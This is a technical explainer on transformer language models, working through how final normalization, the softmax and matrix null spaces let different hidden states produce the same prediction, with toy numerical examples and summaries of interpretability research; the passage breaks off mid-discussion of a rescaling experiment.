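# Activation differences that do not change a transformer's output: normalization, softmax shifts and null spaces

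## From hidden state to prediction: the steps where information can be lost

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, and converts the final version of that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, the vector has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

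Two final hidden states can be far apart and still give the same probabilities. Doubling every entry of the vector moves it by a distance equal to its original length, but leaves the prediction unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the code. This happens because several of the few fixed operations between the vector and the probabilities discard part of their input. The loss matters to anyone who compares activations, as interpretability researchers constantly do when they study how trained networks compute their answers. Ordinary distance counts the whole difference between two states, including any part that doesn't affect the output.

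### The residual stream and the pre-norm layout

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers (small feedforward networks) work on one position at a time. Both add their output to the stream without overwriting anything, so a later layer can erase what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) relies on the same sum to split the input to any component exactly into contributions from identifiable earlier components.

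In a pre-norm transformer, no layer works on the raw stream. Each one receives a normalized copy:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The first term carries $x_\ell$ through unchanged. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes this layout as the default in modern language models, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. The earliest transformers normalized after the addition instead, so the normalization acted on the stream itself.

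Not every current model fits this pattern. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a variant, Peri-LN, that normalizes both a layer's input and its output, and lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. *LayerRoPE* (2026), however, classifies OLMo 2 as post-norm. The labels are evidently loose, so it is safer to check in a model's code whether a given layer receives a normalized copy or the raw stream, because what the layer can respond to depends on this.

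### From the final hidden state to probabilities

Call the stream after the last layer the final hidden state, $h$. Three operations remain: a final normalization, a matrix multiplication and the softmax.

The normalization is usually one of two kinds. LayerNorm, in the form that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give it, is

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - m(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h) + \epsilon}} \odot g + b.$$

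LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by its own learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) obtains the other kind of normalization, RMSNorm, from LayerNorm by setting the mean and the bias to zero, which leaves a division by the root mean square of the entries. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm.

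Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $w_t$ for each token $t$. The dot product of $w_t$ with the normalized state is that token's logit $z_t$, a score that can be any real number. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

All three steps can map different inputs to the same output. The normalization discards the length of the state (LayerNorm also discards its mean), a matrix discards any component of its input in its null space, and the softmax gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. Earlier layers also contain normalizations and matrices, but information that one layer discards remains in the residual stream, where a later layer may use it.

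### Folding the gain into the next matrix

A matrix multiplication always follows normalization, so one can move the learned gain into that matrix and study a plain normalization with no learned parameters.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this for both kinds of normalization with a single formula,

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{g \odot Ph}{\sigma(h)} + b,$$

where $\sigma(h)$ is the scale that the normalization divides by and $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. For RMSNorm, $P$ is the identity and $b$ is zero. Take the dot product with a token's row $w_t$. Multiplying by $g$ and subtracting the mean are both symmetric operations, so each can move across the dot product from the state to the row:

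$$w_t \cdot (g \odot Ph) = (g \odot w_t) \cdot Ph = P(g \odot w_t) \cdot h.$$

With the new row $u_t = P(g \odot w_t)$, the logit becomes

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h}{\sigma(h)} + w_t \cdot b.$$

No logit has changed, and the bias has turned into one fixed number per token.

We can check this by hand with a four-entry state. Let the state be $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$, and let the gain be $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$. Multiplying the row $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ by the gain entry by entry gives $(2, 0, 0, -0.5)$, and subtracting the mean of that result gives $(1.625, -0.375, -0.375, -0.875)$. The dot product of this last vector with the state is 7.5, so the logit is $7.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 3.35. Normalizing the state, multiplying it by the gain and taking its dot product with the original row gives the same logit.

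The same trick works for the input matrices of attention and MLP layers. Stolfo and colleagues apply it to the MLP input weights before their analysis.

The scale $\sigma(h)$ depends on the state, so no fixed matrix can absorb it. Elhage and colleagues therefore fold everything else and treat the scale as a separate, variable factor. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does put $1/\sigma$ inside the folded matrix, but only by holding $\sigma$ constant; in the actual network that matrix would differ from one state to the next. Since $h$ is a sum of component outputs, $u_t \cdot h$ splits into one term per component, but all of these terms are divided by the same $\sigma(h)$, which every component has some influence on.

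### Exact invariance, and other reasons for a small effect

An exact invariance is a change of any size that leaves the output identical in exact arithmetic, whatever the training data. It follows from the formula, so establishing it requires no experiment. For normalization and softmax, the proof does not depend on the weights, so a network has these invariances before training. Null spaces do depend on the weights, since training determines which directions, if any, a matrix maps to zero, but for a given set of weights the guarantee covers every input.

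A change to an activation may have little effect on the output because a matrix shrinks it without erasing it. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find a set of orthogonal input directions for GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix and rank them by how much the matrix stretches each one. The stretch factors drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions, so changes along roughly the last dozen barely affect the logits. But the matrix is linear, so a change a hundred times larger along one of these directions moves the logits a hundred times as far. The analyst therefore has to choose how small an effect to treat as negligible.

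In trained networks, the output also hardly responds to modest changes around a typical state. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolates the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's state towards another's. The output barely changes within what the paper calls a stable region, and the path between two prompts typically crosses a single boundary. Randomly initialized models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with more training or a larger model. This distinguishes stable regions from exact invariances such as the softmax's symmetry, which is the same in trained and untrained networks.

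Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far a state can be rotated before later activations change substantially. They rotated the stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded how far it moved at the second-to-last layer. They held the state's length fixed; otherwise, some of the apparent robustness might have come from normalization discarding length. In six models, substantial changes began after a smaller rotation along directions that represent one concept, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two such directions. They summarize this difference with an exponent, which would be 2 if, after allowing for each direction's own sensitivity, only the overall size of a perturbation mattered. The exponent was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. An exact invariance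 of the architecture would not be expected to treat directions for gender or wealth differently from random ones.

To explain the flatness, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that successive layers pull displaced states back towards attracting regions called basins. One piece of evidence is that artificial states at first grow or shrink abnormally as they pass through the layers, but gradually come to behave like natural ones. This mechanism is still a hypothesis, but their steering experiment gives stronger evidence that a large enough push in the right direction moves a state out of the flat region. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the state at a single token position into the basin for refusals was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

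Other components can also partly compensate for a change. Researchers often test a component by ablating it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with a neutral value. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) reported the same effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* when they ablated single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in many models on general text. The repair was incomplete and erratic, and on some prompts it more than made up for the loss.

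Later components that seem to repair the damage from deleting a neuron may have been opposing its signal all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually turned down a key neuron's signal, as far as the value it takes for the opposite statement. If later components switched on only after damage, their contributions should stay level and then jump. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution instead changed along a nearly straight line, and in 52 of those the later component worked against the key neuron's signal. For example, suppose a neuron adds 10 to the gap between two logits and a later component, in response, subtracts 3. Deleting the neuron removes both contributions, so the gap falls by 7 instead of the 10 expected from the neuron's contribution alone.

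Rushing and Nanda list changes in the final normalization's scale as one of two mechanisms of self-repair, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the effect they audited to renormalization. Both findings can be right, because Ahmad and colleagues used one narrow task and chose components for their connection to words for truth and falsity. Their figure is therefore weak evidence about attention heads on ordinary text. Compensation is a cancellation between components, so freezing the later layers at their original outputs should restore the missing effect. That would not happen if the architecture had discarded the change.

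The distinction between flatness and compensation is not sharp, because on Finlayson and colleagues' account the later layers make the network flat. But no layer follows the final hidden state, so nothing can compensate for a change there, and flatness can come only from the softmax, when one token already has nearly all the probability.

### A toy model

The last three operations are small enough to work through on paper. This example uses a model of width 4 with three tokens, A, B and C, and a LayerNorm without gain, bias or $\epsilon$. Omitting the gain and bias makes little difference, because a gain would only change the rows of the unembedding and a bias would only add a fixed number to each logit.

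Let the final hidden state be $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$. Its mean is 0 and the average of its squared entries is $(9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The normalized state is about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$.

The dot products of the three unembedding rows with $x$ itself are 6, 2 and −2. Dividing them by $\sqrt{5}$ gives the logits. The exponentials of the logits are about 14.6, 2.4 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum, about 17.5, gives the probabilities.

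| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 2.68 | 0.84 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| C | (0, −1, 1, 0) | −0.89 | 0.02 |

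## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm discard

LayerNorm subtracts the mean and then divides, which Brody, Alon and Yahav prove is equivalent to a projection followed by a rescaling (*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, 2023). RMSNorm only rescales. The projection discards the same direction for every state, but what the rescaling discards depends on the state.

### A projection and a rescaling

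Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of $d$ ones, where $d$ is the number of entries in a state. Its direction is the uniform direction. The mean of a state $h$ is $m(h) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot h)/d$, so subtracting the mean from every entry gives

$$Ph = h - \frac{\mathbf{1}\cdot h}{d}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Because $\mathbf{1}$ has squared length $d$, the subtracted term is the component of $h$ along the uniform direction. The matrix $P$ removes that component and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. The entries of $Ph$ sum to zero, so $Ph$ lies in the hyperplane orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}$.

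The standard deviation is the length of this projected vector, up to a constant:

$$\sigma(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - m(h))^2} = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Leaving aside the gain, the bias and the small constant $\epsilon$, LayerNorm is therefore

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{Ph}{\sigma(h)} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Ph}{\lVert Ph\rVert}.$$

Every output has entries that sum to zero and a length of $\sqrt{d}$. The zero-sum condition leaves $d-1$ dimensions and the fixed length removes one more, so the outputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d-2$. This sphere is a circle when the output has three entries, and it has dimension 766 in GPT-2 Small, where the output has 768.

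RMSNorm computes $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ without first projecting out the mean, so its outputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d-1$. If the mean of $h$ is already zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result.

The learned gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and the bias shifts it, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves for LayerNorm. The gain also changes the missing direction, which was uniform before. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that if no gain entry is zero, the outputs minus the bias are orthogonal to the vector of reciprocals $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$. This is because the gains cancel in the dot product, leaving the sum of the normalized entries, which is zero.

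The gain and bias cannot restore the mean and standard deviation that LayerNorm removes, because these are computed anew for every state while the gain and bias are fixed. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) contrasts this with batch normalization, an older method that uses one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, computed over many examples, which a fixed gain and bias could undo.

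### The mean has a fixed direction, the scale does not

The toy model from the previous section had the state $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ and gave its three tokens probabilities of 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02. Adding 5 to every entry gives $(8, 6, 4, 2)$, which has mean 5. LayerNorm subtracts this mean and recovers $x$, so the probabilities stay the same even though the state has moved a distance of 10, more than twice the length of $x$ (about 4.5).

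Doubling $x$ gives $(6, 2, -2, -6)$. The standard deviation also doubles, so dividing by it cancels the factor of 2. Doubling is a radial change, which means it multiplies the state by a positive number and keeps its direction.

| Final hidden state | Probabilities of A, B, C with LayerNorm | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| $x$ plus 5 in every entry | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 |
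| $2x$ | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| $-x$ | 0.02, 0.14, 0.84 | 0.02, 0.14, 0.84 |

With RMSNorm, adding 5 to every coordinate of the state flattens the prediction. The addition raises the root mean square from 2.24 to 5.48, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. It has no other effect on the logits because each of the three unembedding rows sums to zero. If the rows did not sum to zero, the logits would also shift by different amounts.

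The last line of the table shows that a negative factor changes the output. Multiplying by −1 leaves the standard deviation positive, so the output changes sign, and here tokens A and C swap probabilities. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, derives the method's scale invariance from the identity $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, which holds only when $\alpha$ is not negative. Brody and colleagues make the same point for LayerNorm, which maps any plane containing the uniform direction $\mathbf{1}$ to two opposite points, one for each side of the line through $\mathbf{1}$. (States on the line itself have no direction left after the projection.) The states that share an output with $h$ are therefore those of the form $ah + k\mathbf{1}$, where $a$ is positive and $k$ is any number.

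LayerNorm removes the mean of every state along the same line, the uniform direction. It also removes scale, along the ray from the origin through the mean-centered state, so that direction depends on the state. RMSNorm removes only scale, along the ray through the original state. LayerNorm is sometimes said to remove "two directions", the mean and the scale, which is misleading because scale has no fixed direction.

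In the toy model, for example, doubling $x$ adds the vector $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ to it and leaves the output unchanged. The model gives token C a probability of 0.84 for the state $(-1, -3, 3, 1)$. Adding the same vector to that state gives $(2, -2, 2, -2)$, for which all three logits are equal and each token has a probability of one third.

For the same reason, an analyst can use one fixed matrix, $P$, to remove the mean from every state before comparing them, but no fixed matrix can remove the scale and keep the direction. A linear map's output for $2h$ is twice its output for $h$, so the difference in scale remains. An analyst can calculate how much of the difference between two states lies along $\mathbf{1}$ from that difference alone, but must also know one of the states to calculate how much of it is radial.

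The derivative of LayerNorm says the same about small changes. If $c$ is the unit vector along $Ph$, a small change $\delta$ to the state changes the output by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\left(P\delta - (c\cdot\delta)\,c\right).$$

This is zero exactly when $\delta$ lies in the plane spanned by $\mathbf{1}$ and $c$. In any other direction, a $\delta$ of fixed size has less effect on a state with a large $\sigma(h)$, because it turns that state through a smaller angle.

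### Why no later layer can see the mean

In a pre-norm model, the uniform component stays in the residual stream, but no layer can use it because LayerNorm removes it from each layer's input.

Suppose someone adds $k\mathbf{1}$ to the stream before some layer. The layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, which is unchanged, so its output is unchanged too. The stream after the layer is then the old stream plus $k\mathbf{1}$. The same holds at every later layer, until the final normalization removes $k\mathbf{1}$ just before the unembedding. Attention also works only on normalized copies, so it is unaffected. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, use this argument to show that adding a different multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ at every layer does not affect what the model computes.

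They then remove the useless component permanently by subtracting the mean from the initial embeddings and adjusting the last matrix and bias of every attention and MLP layer so that the layer's output always has mean zero. A sum of zero-mean vectors has mean zero, so the stream never acquires a uniform component, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm everywhere without changing the model's function. They also drop the last entry of each state, which can be computed from the others because the entries sum to zero. A LayerNorm model of width $d$ is thus equivalent to a model whose stream has $d-1$ entries, so GPT-2 Small effectively has a stream of width 767. The conversions cut running time by 1% to 10%.

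*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into an algorithm for arbitrary networks. The algorithm traces each LayerNorm's input back to the layers that produced it. A linear layer's weights can be adjusted so that its output has zero mean, and residual additions and multiplications by a single number preserve that zero mean. Operations such as ReLU and softmax generally do not. The algorithm could replace every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT with an RMSNorm without changing the outputs. During training, the two versions are no longer exactly equivalent if the network uses dropout (randomly setting some activations to zero).

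The same is not true of the scale. Doubling the stream before the last layer does not double what that layer adds, so the final state usually points in a different direction. In a model with RMSNorm, layers can also read from and write to the uniform direction like any other.

### How much of a trained state lies along the uniform direction

LayerNorm is exactly invariant to a state's mean, but this invariance may account for very little of the distance between real states. If trained models rarely produce states whose mean is far from zero, subtracting the mean removes almost nothing.

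Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, measured the angle between each state and the uniform direction just before normalization, and averaged the angles over all layers. An angle of 90° means that the state has a mean of zero.

| Model | Normalization | Width | Angle to the uniform direction (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1600 | 101.48° ± 3.20° |
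| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2048 | 89.63° ± 1.84° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2048 | 89.88° ± 1.84° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4096 | 88.74° ± 1.68° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4096 | 89.27° ± 1.58° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4096 | 89.47° ± 0.15° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4096 | 90.01° ± 0.15° |

The squared cosine of the angle is the share of a state's squared length that lies along the uniform direction. This share is about 4% for GPT-2 XL, roughly 0.1% for the other four LayerNorm models, and about 0.01% or less for the two Llama models. A random direction in 4096 dimensions would capture 0.02% on average, so the small shares are not surprising. Gupta and colleagues also note that two random vectors in a space this large are nearly always close to orthogonal.

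They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. Their data support this at inference for four of the five LayerNorm models. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which matters because researchers use the GPT-2 family heavily.

The angles also describe individual states, while an analyst comparing activations cares about differences between states. In GPT-2 XL, the small spread around 101° suggests that the mean is negative in nearly all states, so much of it should cancel when one state is subtracted from another. The share of a typical difference that lies along $\mathbf{1}$ could therefore be well below 4%, or it could be larger if the states have another large component in common that also cancels. Finding the actual share would require measuring the differences directly.

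The evidence on whether the projection helps during training is mixed. Guo and colleagues trained small image classifiers and found that LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm did. RMSNorm lagged behind LayerNorm in a translation experiment, but the two were nearly equal on a 100-class image task (57.3% and 57.1% accuracy). Brody and colleagues give a reason why the projection might help attention. An attention head scores each position by the dot product of a query vector with that position's key. If every key is orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}$, a query along $\mathbf{1}$ gives all positions the same score, so the head can take a plain average. They trained one-layer models of width 8 to name the most frequent token in a sequence. The models with the projection learned to align their queries with $\mathbf{1}$, and those without it needed three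 times as many training steps. They caution that the effects are less evident in larger models, and the success of the Llama models shows that large transformers can train well without the projection.

Discarding the scale is likely to matter far more than discarding the mean when comparing activations in trained models, because their states vary greatly in length. In Gupta and colleagues' data, states in Llama-3-8B had an average length of about 12 and a maximum of 549. In GPT-2 XL, the average was 237 and the maximum 7,186. After normalization, gain and bias, the longest state in either model was less than twice the average length.

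### The stabilizing constant

The formulas so far leave out $\epsilon$, whose default value in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is $10^{-5}$. Riechers includes it in a closed formula, which without gain and bias reads

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Ph}{\sqrt{\lVert Ph\rVert^2 + d\epsilon}}.$$

A positive $\epsilon$ doesn't affect the mean invariance, because $h$ enters the formula only through $Ph$, but it makes the scale invariance approximate. Multiplying the state by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c^2$, so the output still depends slightly on the length of the input. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves both facts, and shows that exact scale invariance requires $\epsilon = 0$ unless the gain is zero. The outputs fall just inside the sphere instead of on it, and further inside when the projected state is shorter.

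The toy state has a variance of 5, and doubling it changes the logits by less than one part in a million. But dividing the state by 1,000 reduces the variance to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half the size of $\epsilon$. This shrinks the logits to 58% of their original values and lowers the probability of token A from 0.84 to 0.67. As the state approaches zero, all the logits approach zero too, and the probability of each token approaches one third.

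Typical states in Llama-3-8B are far from this regime. At the average length, the mean squared entry is about 0.036, thousands of times larger than the constant $10^{-5}$, so the constant shortens the output by about 0.01%. Individual states can be much shorter than average, and the effect on them may be larger.

At the start of training, $\epsilon$ can dominate the denominator in RMSNorm. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, studied models with RMSNorm whose initial weights were unusually small. They calculate that at a width of 2048, the mean squared entry of a state would then be about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly a fortieth of the usual $\epsilon$. RMSNorm would therefore divide every state by nearly the same number, and differences in scale between states would remain in the output. When they lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ in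 such models with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss fell by about 0.038. In models with standard initial weights, the same adjustment changed the loss by only about 0.001, as one would expect if the mean squared entries of their states were already far larger than $\epsilon$.

### Normalization puts the logits on an ellipsoid

An outsider can detect the loss of scale from a model's outputs. The final normalization places every state on a sphere, and the gain and unembedding then apply a linear map, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. All of the model's logit vectors therefore lie on one ellipsoid, whatever the prompt. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output, and credits earlier work by Carlini and colleagues for the constraint.

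The logits have one entry per vocabulary token, far more than the state has, but the ellipsoid spans at most $d$ dimensions. With LayerNorm it spans at most $d-1$, because the projection removes one dimension. Language model services usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, and these determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. Subtracting their average over all tokens gives the centred logits, which also lie on an ellipsoid.

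To test whether a model produced an output, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta undo the model's unembedding, bias and gain, then check whether the recovered vector has the length that normalization would have given it. They tried this with outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, after adjusting each output to fit the other models' vocabularies and linear constraints. The model that had produced the output always gave the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint before it. Forging the signature without the weights is hard because it requires fitting the ellipsoid to observed outputs, and the known methods take time proportional to the sixth power of the width.

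If the map from normalized states to centred logits has no null space, the probabilities determine the normalized state, at least in exact arithmetic. Of the $d$ degrees of freedom in a final hidden state, RMSNorm discards one, the length. LayerNorm discards two, the mean and the length of the state after the mean is subtracted. The probabilities still contain everything else, although much of it may be in differences too small to affect which token the model picks. The vector recovered from the probabilities has the same length whatever the original state was, so no amount of output data can reveal the original length.

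A model with a final normalization also can't become arbitrarily confident by lengthening its final state. Let $u_t$ and $u_s$ be the unembedding rows of two tokens with the gain and mean subtraction folded in. Apart from a fixed number that comes from the bias, the gap between their logits is the dot product of $u_t - u_s$ with a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ at most, so

$$|z_t - z_s| \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert u_t - u_s\rVert.$$

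In the toy model, this limits the gap between tokens A and C to 4. The state $x$ gives a gap of 3.58, and no multiple of $x$ gives a larger one.

The constant $\epsilon$ puts real outputs slightly inside the ellipsoid. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta plotted the lengths of normalized states for a model of width 64 and for a Llama 3 model of width 4096. The lengths clustered just below the maximum in both models, more tightly in the larger one. When they reconstructed the ellipsoid of a small model from its outputs alone, they slightly underestimated how far the unembedding stretches the sphere because of $\epsilon$.

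### Models that keep the scale

These invariances belong to particular normalization layers, and a transformer can do without them. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces every normalization layer, including the final one, with a function called Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The number $\alpha$ and the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. The function squashes each entry separately and computes no mean or standard deviation. Since tanh is strictly increasing, two different states always give different outputs if $\alpha$ and the entries of $\gamma$ are nonzero. Large entries come out nearly equal, so differences between them have only a small effect on the output, but this is not an exact invariance.

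In the toy model with $\alpha = 0.5$, every entry of $\gamma$ equal to 1 and $\beta$ equal to zero, the state $x$ gives token A a probability of 0.76. Doubling $x$ raises this to 0.83, and adding 5 to every entry of $x$ lowers it to 0.38.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for better functions of this kind, which led to one based on the error function, also S-shaped. The paper reports that this function outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh in image recognition and generation, speech representation and DNA modelling. Researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm.

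Some recent designs instead fix the length of the residual stream. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) removes the part of each layer's output that points along the current state, then uses the remainder to rotate the state instead of adding to it. The state keeps the length it had at the embedding throughout the network, so no layer can store information in its length. In tests on small GPT-style models of up to 36 layers, the method reached lower losses than standard pre-norm training.

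For now these are exceptions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta note that virtually all widely used language models have a final normalization layer. With this layer, the length of the final hidden state affects the prediction only slightly, through $\epsilon$.

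## Why rescaling a middle layer changes the prediction

Since the length of the final hidden state hardly matters, it is tempting to argue that the length of the stream does not matter anywhere in the network:

1. In a pre-norm transformer, every layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, and so does the unembedding.
2. Normalization removes the scale.
3. So no layer can respond to the scale of the stream it reads.
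4. So the scale of the stream never affects the prediction.

Apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$, the first three statements are true. The fourth doesn't follow, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized residual stream.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) write in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the forward computation depends on the direction of a state "far more than on its scale", and that magnitude is "close to free" in the forward pass. How much the magnitude of a middle layer's state affects the prediction depends on what the later layers add to that state.

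### The skip connection keeps the scale

The path around a layer is called the skip connection. Suppose someone multiplies the stream by a positive number $c$ just before layer $\ell$. The layer reads the same normalized copy as before and writes the same output, so the new stream is

$$c\,x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)) = c\left(x_\ell + \tfrac{1}{c}\,F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell))\right).$$

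The next normalization removes the $c$ outside the brackets but not the $1/c$ inside them. The same happens at every later layer. Multiplying the stream by $c$ at one layer therefore gives exactly the same prediction as leaving the stream alone and dividing the output of every later layer by $c$, so doubling the stream halves the relative weight of those outputs.

In a two-dimensional example, the state is $(10, 0)$ and the next layer writes $(0, 10)$, so the sum points at 45 degrees. If we double the state first, the layer still writes $(0, 10)$, and the sum $(20, 10)$ points at about 27 degrees. The table below shows the predictions these directions give with a final RMSNorm and two tokens whose unembedding rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

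| State before the write | Write | Sum | Angle | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 45° | 0.50 |
| (20, 0) | (0, 10) | (20, 10) | 27° | 0.65 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 10) | 63° | 0.35 |
| (20, 0) | (0, 20) | (20, 20) | 45° | 0.50 |

In the last row, the write doubles along with the state, and the prediction returns to its original value. *u-μP* (2024), a paper on scaling weights and activations for training, proves more generally that rescaling a pre-norm network's stream at every layer doesn't change the output, as long as the writes are rescaled to keep the same ratio to the stream.

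As $c$ grows, the later writes have less effect, and the probability in the example approaches 0.80. This is the prediction we get by skipping the later layer and applying the final normalization and unembedding directly to $(10, 0)$. Reading out a middle state this way is called the logit lens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the logit lens prediction starts to converge on the model's actual prediction only around the middle of the network. Multiplying an early layer's activations by a very large $c$ should therefore make the model's predictions much worse.

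Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe the same dependence as a design flaw. Two states with the same direction and different lengths get similar updates from a layer, but the update turns the short state much further than the long one. Since the layer cannot read the length, it cannot adjust its output to suit each token. The obvious repair is to multiply each write by the current scale of the stream, $\rho_\ell$:

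$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \rho_\ell\,F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)).$$

Doubling the stream would then double every later write and leave the direction of the final state unchanged, so the fourth statement of the argument would be true. But Figliolia and Millidge found the rule highly unstable in training. Early in training, a layer's output tends to point in the same direction as its input, so each layer multiplies the length of the stream, and these factors compound.

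Their working design removes the part of each write that lies along the current state and controls the length of the rest. It keeps the accumulated scale in a separate channel and multiplies the logits by it at the end, so scale affects the model's confidence but not the ranking of tokens. In models with 900 million parameters and 18 to 40 layers, this lowered the training loss at every depth, with the largest drop in the deepest model. The design changes several things at once, so the gain is not a clean measure of how much scale dependence raises the loss.

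### Rotations and rescalings of equal length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested how much scale matters in a trained model. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and LayerNorm. They moved hidden states by a fixed distance, either by rescaling them or by rotating them towards a random orthogonal direction without changing their length. If the distances weren't matched, a rotation could look worse than a rescaling only because it moved the hidden state further.

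The perturbed states typically had lengths of 15 to 25. For a state of length 20, a displacement of 1 is a 5% rescaling or a rotation of about 3 degrees, and a displacement of 5 is a 25% rescaling or a rotation of about 14 degrees.

They randomly lengthened or shortened the state at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15. Repeated rescalings can compound. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) points out that scaling the skip path at every layer multiplies the weight of earlier content by the product of all the factors. Eight successive factors of 1.25 would multiply it by about 6, though random lengthening and shortening partly cancel.

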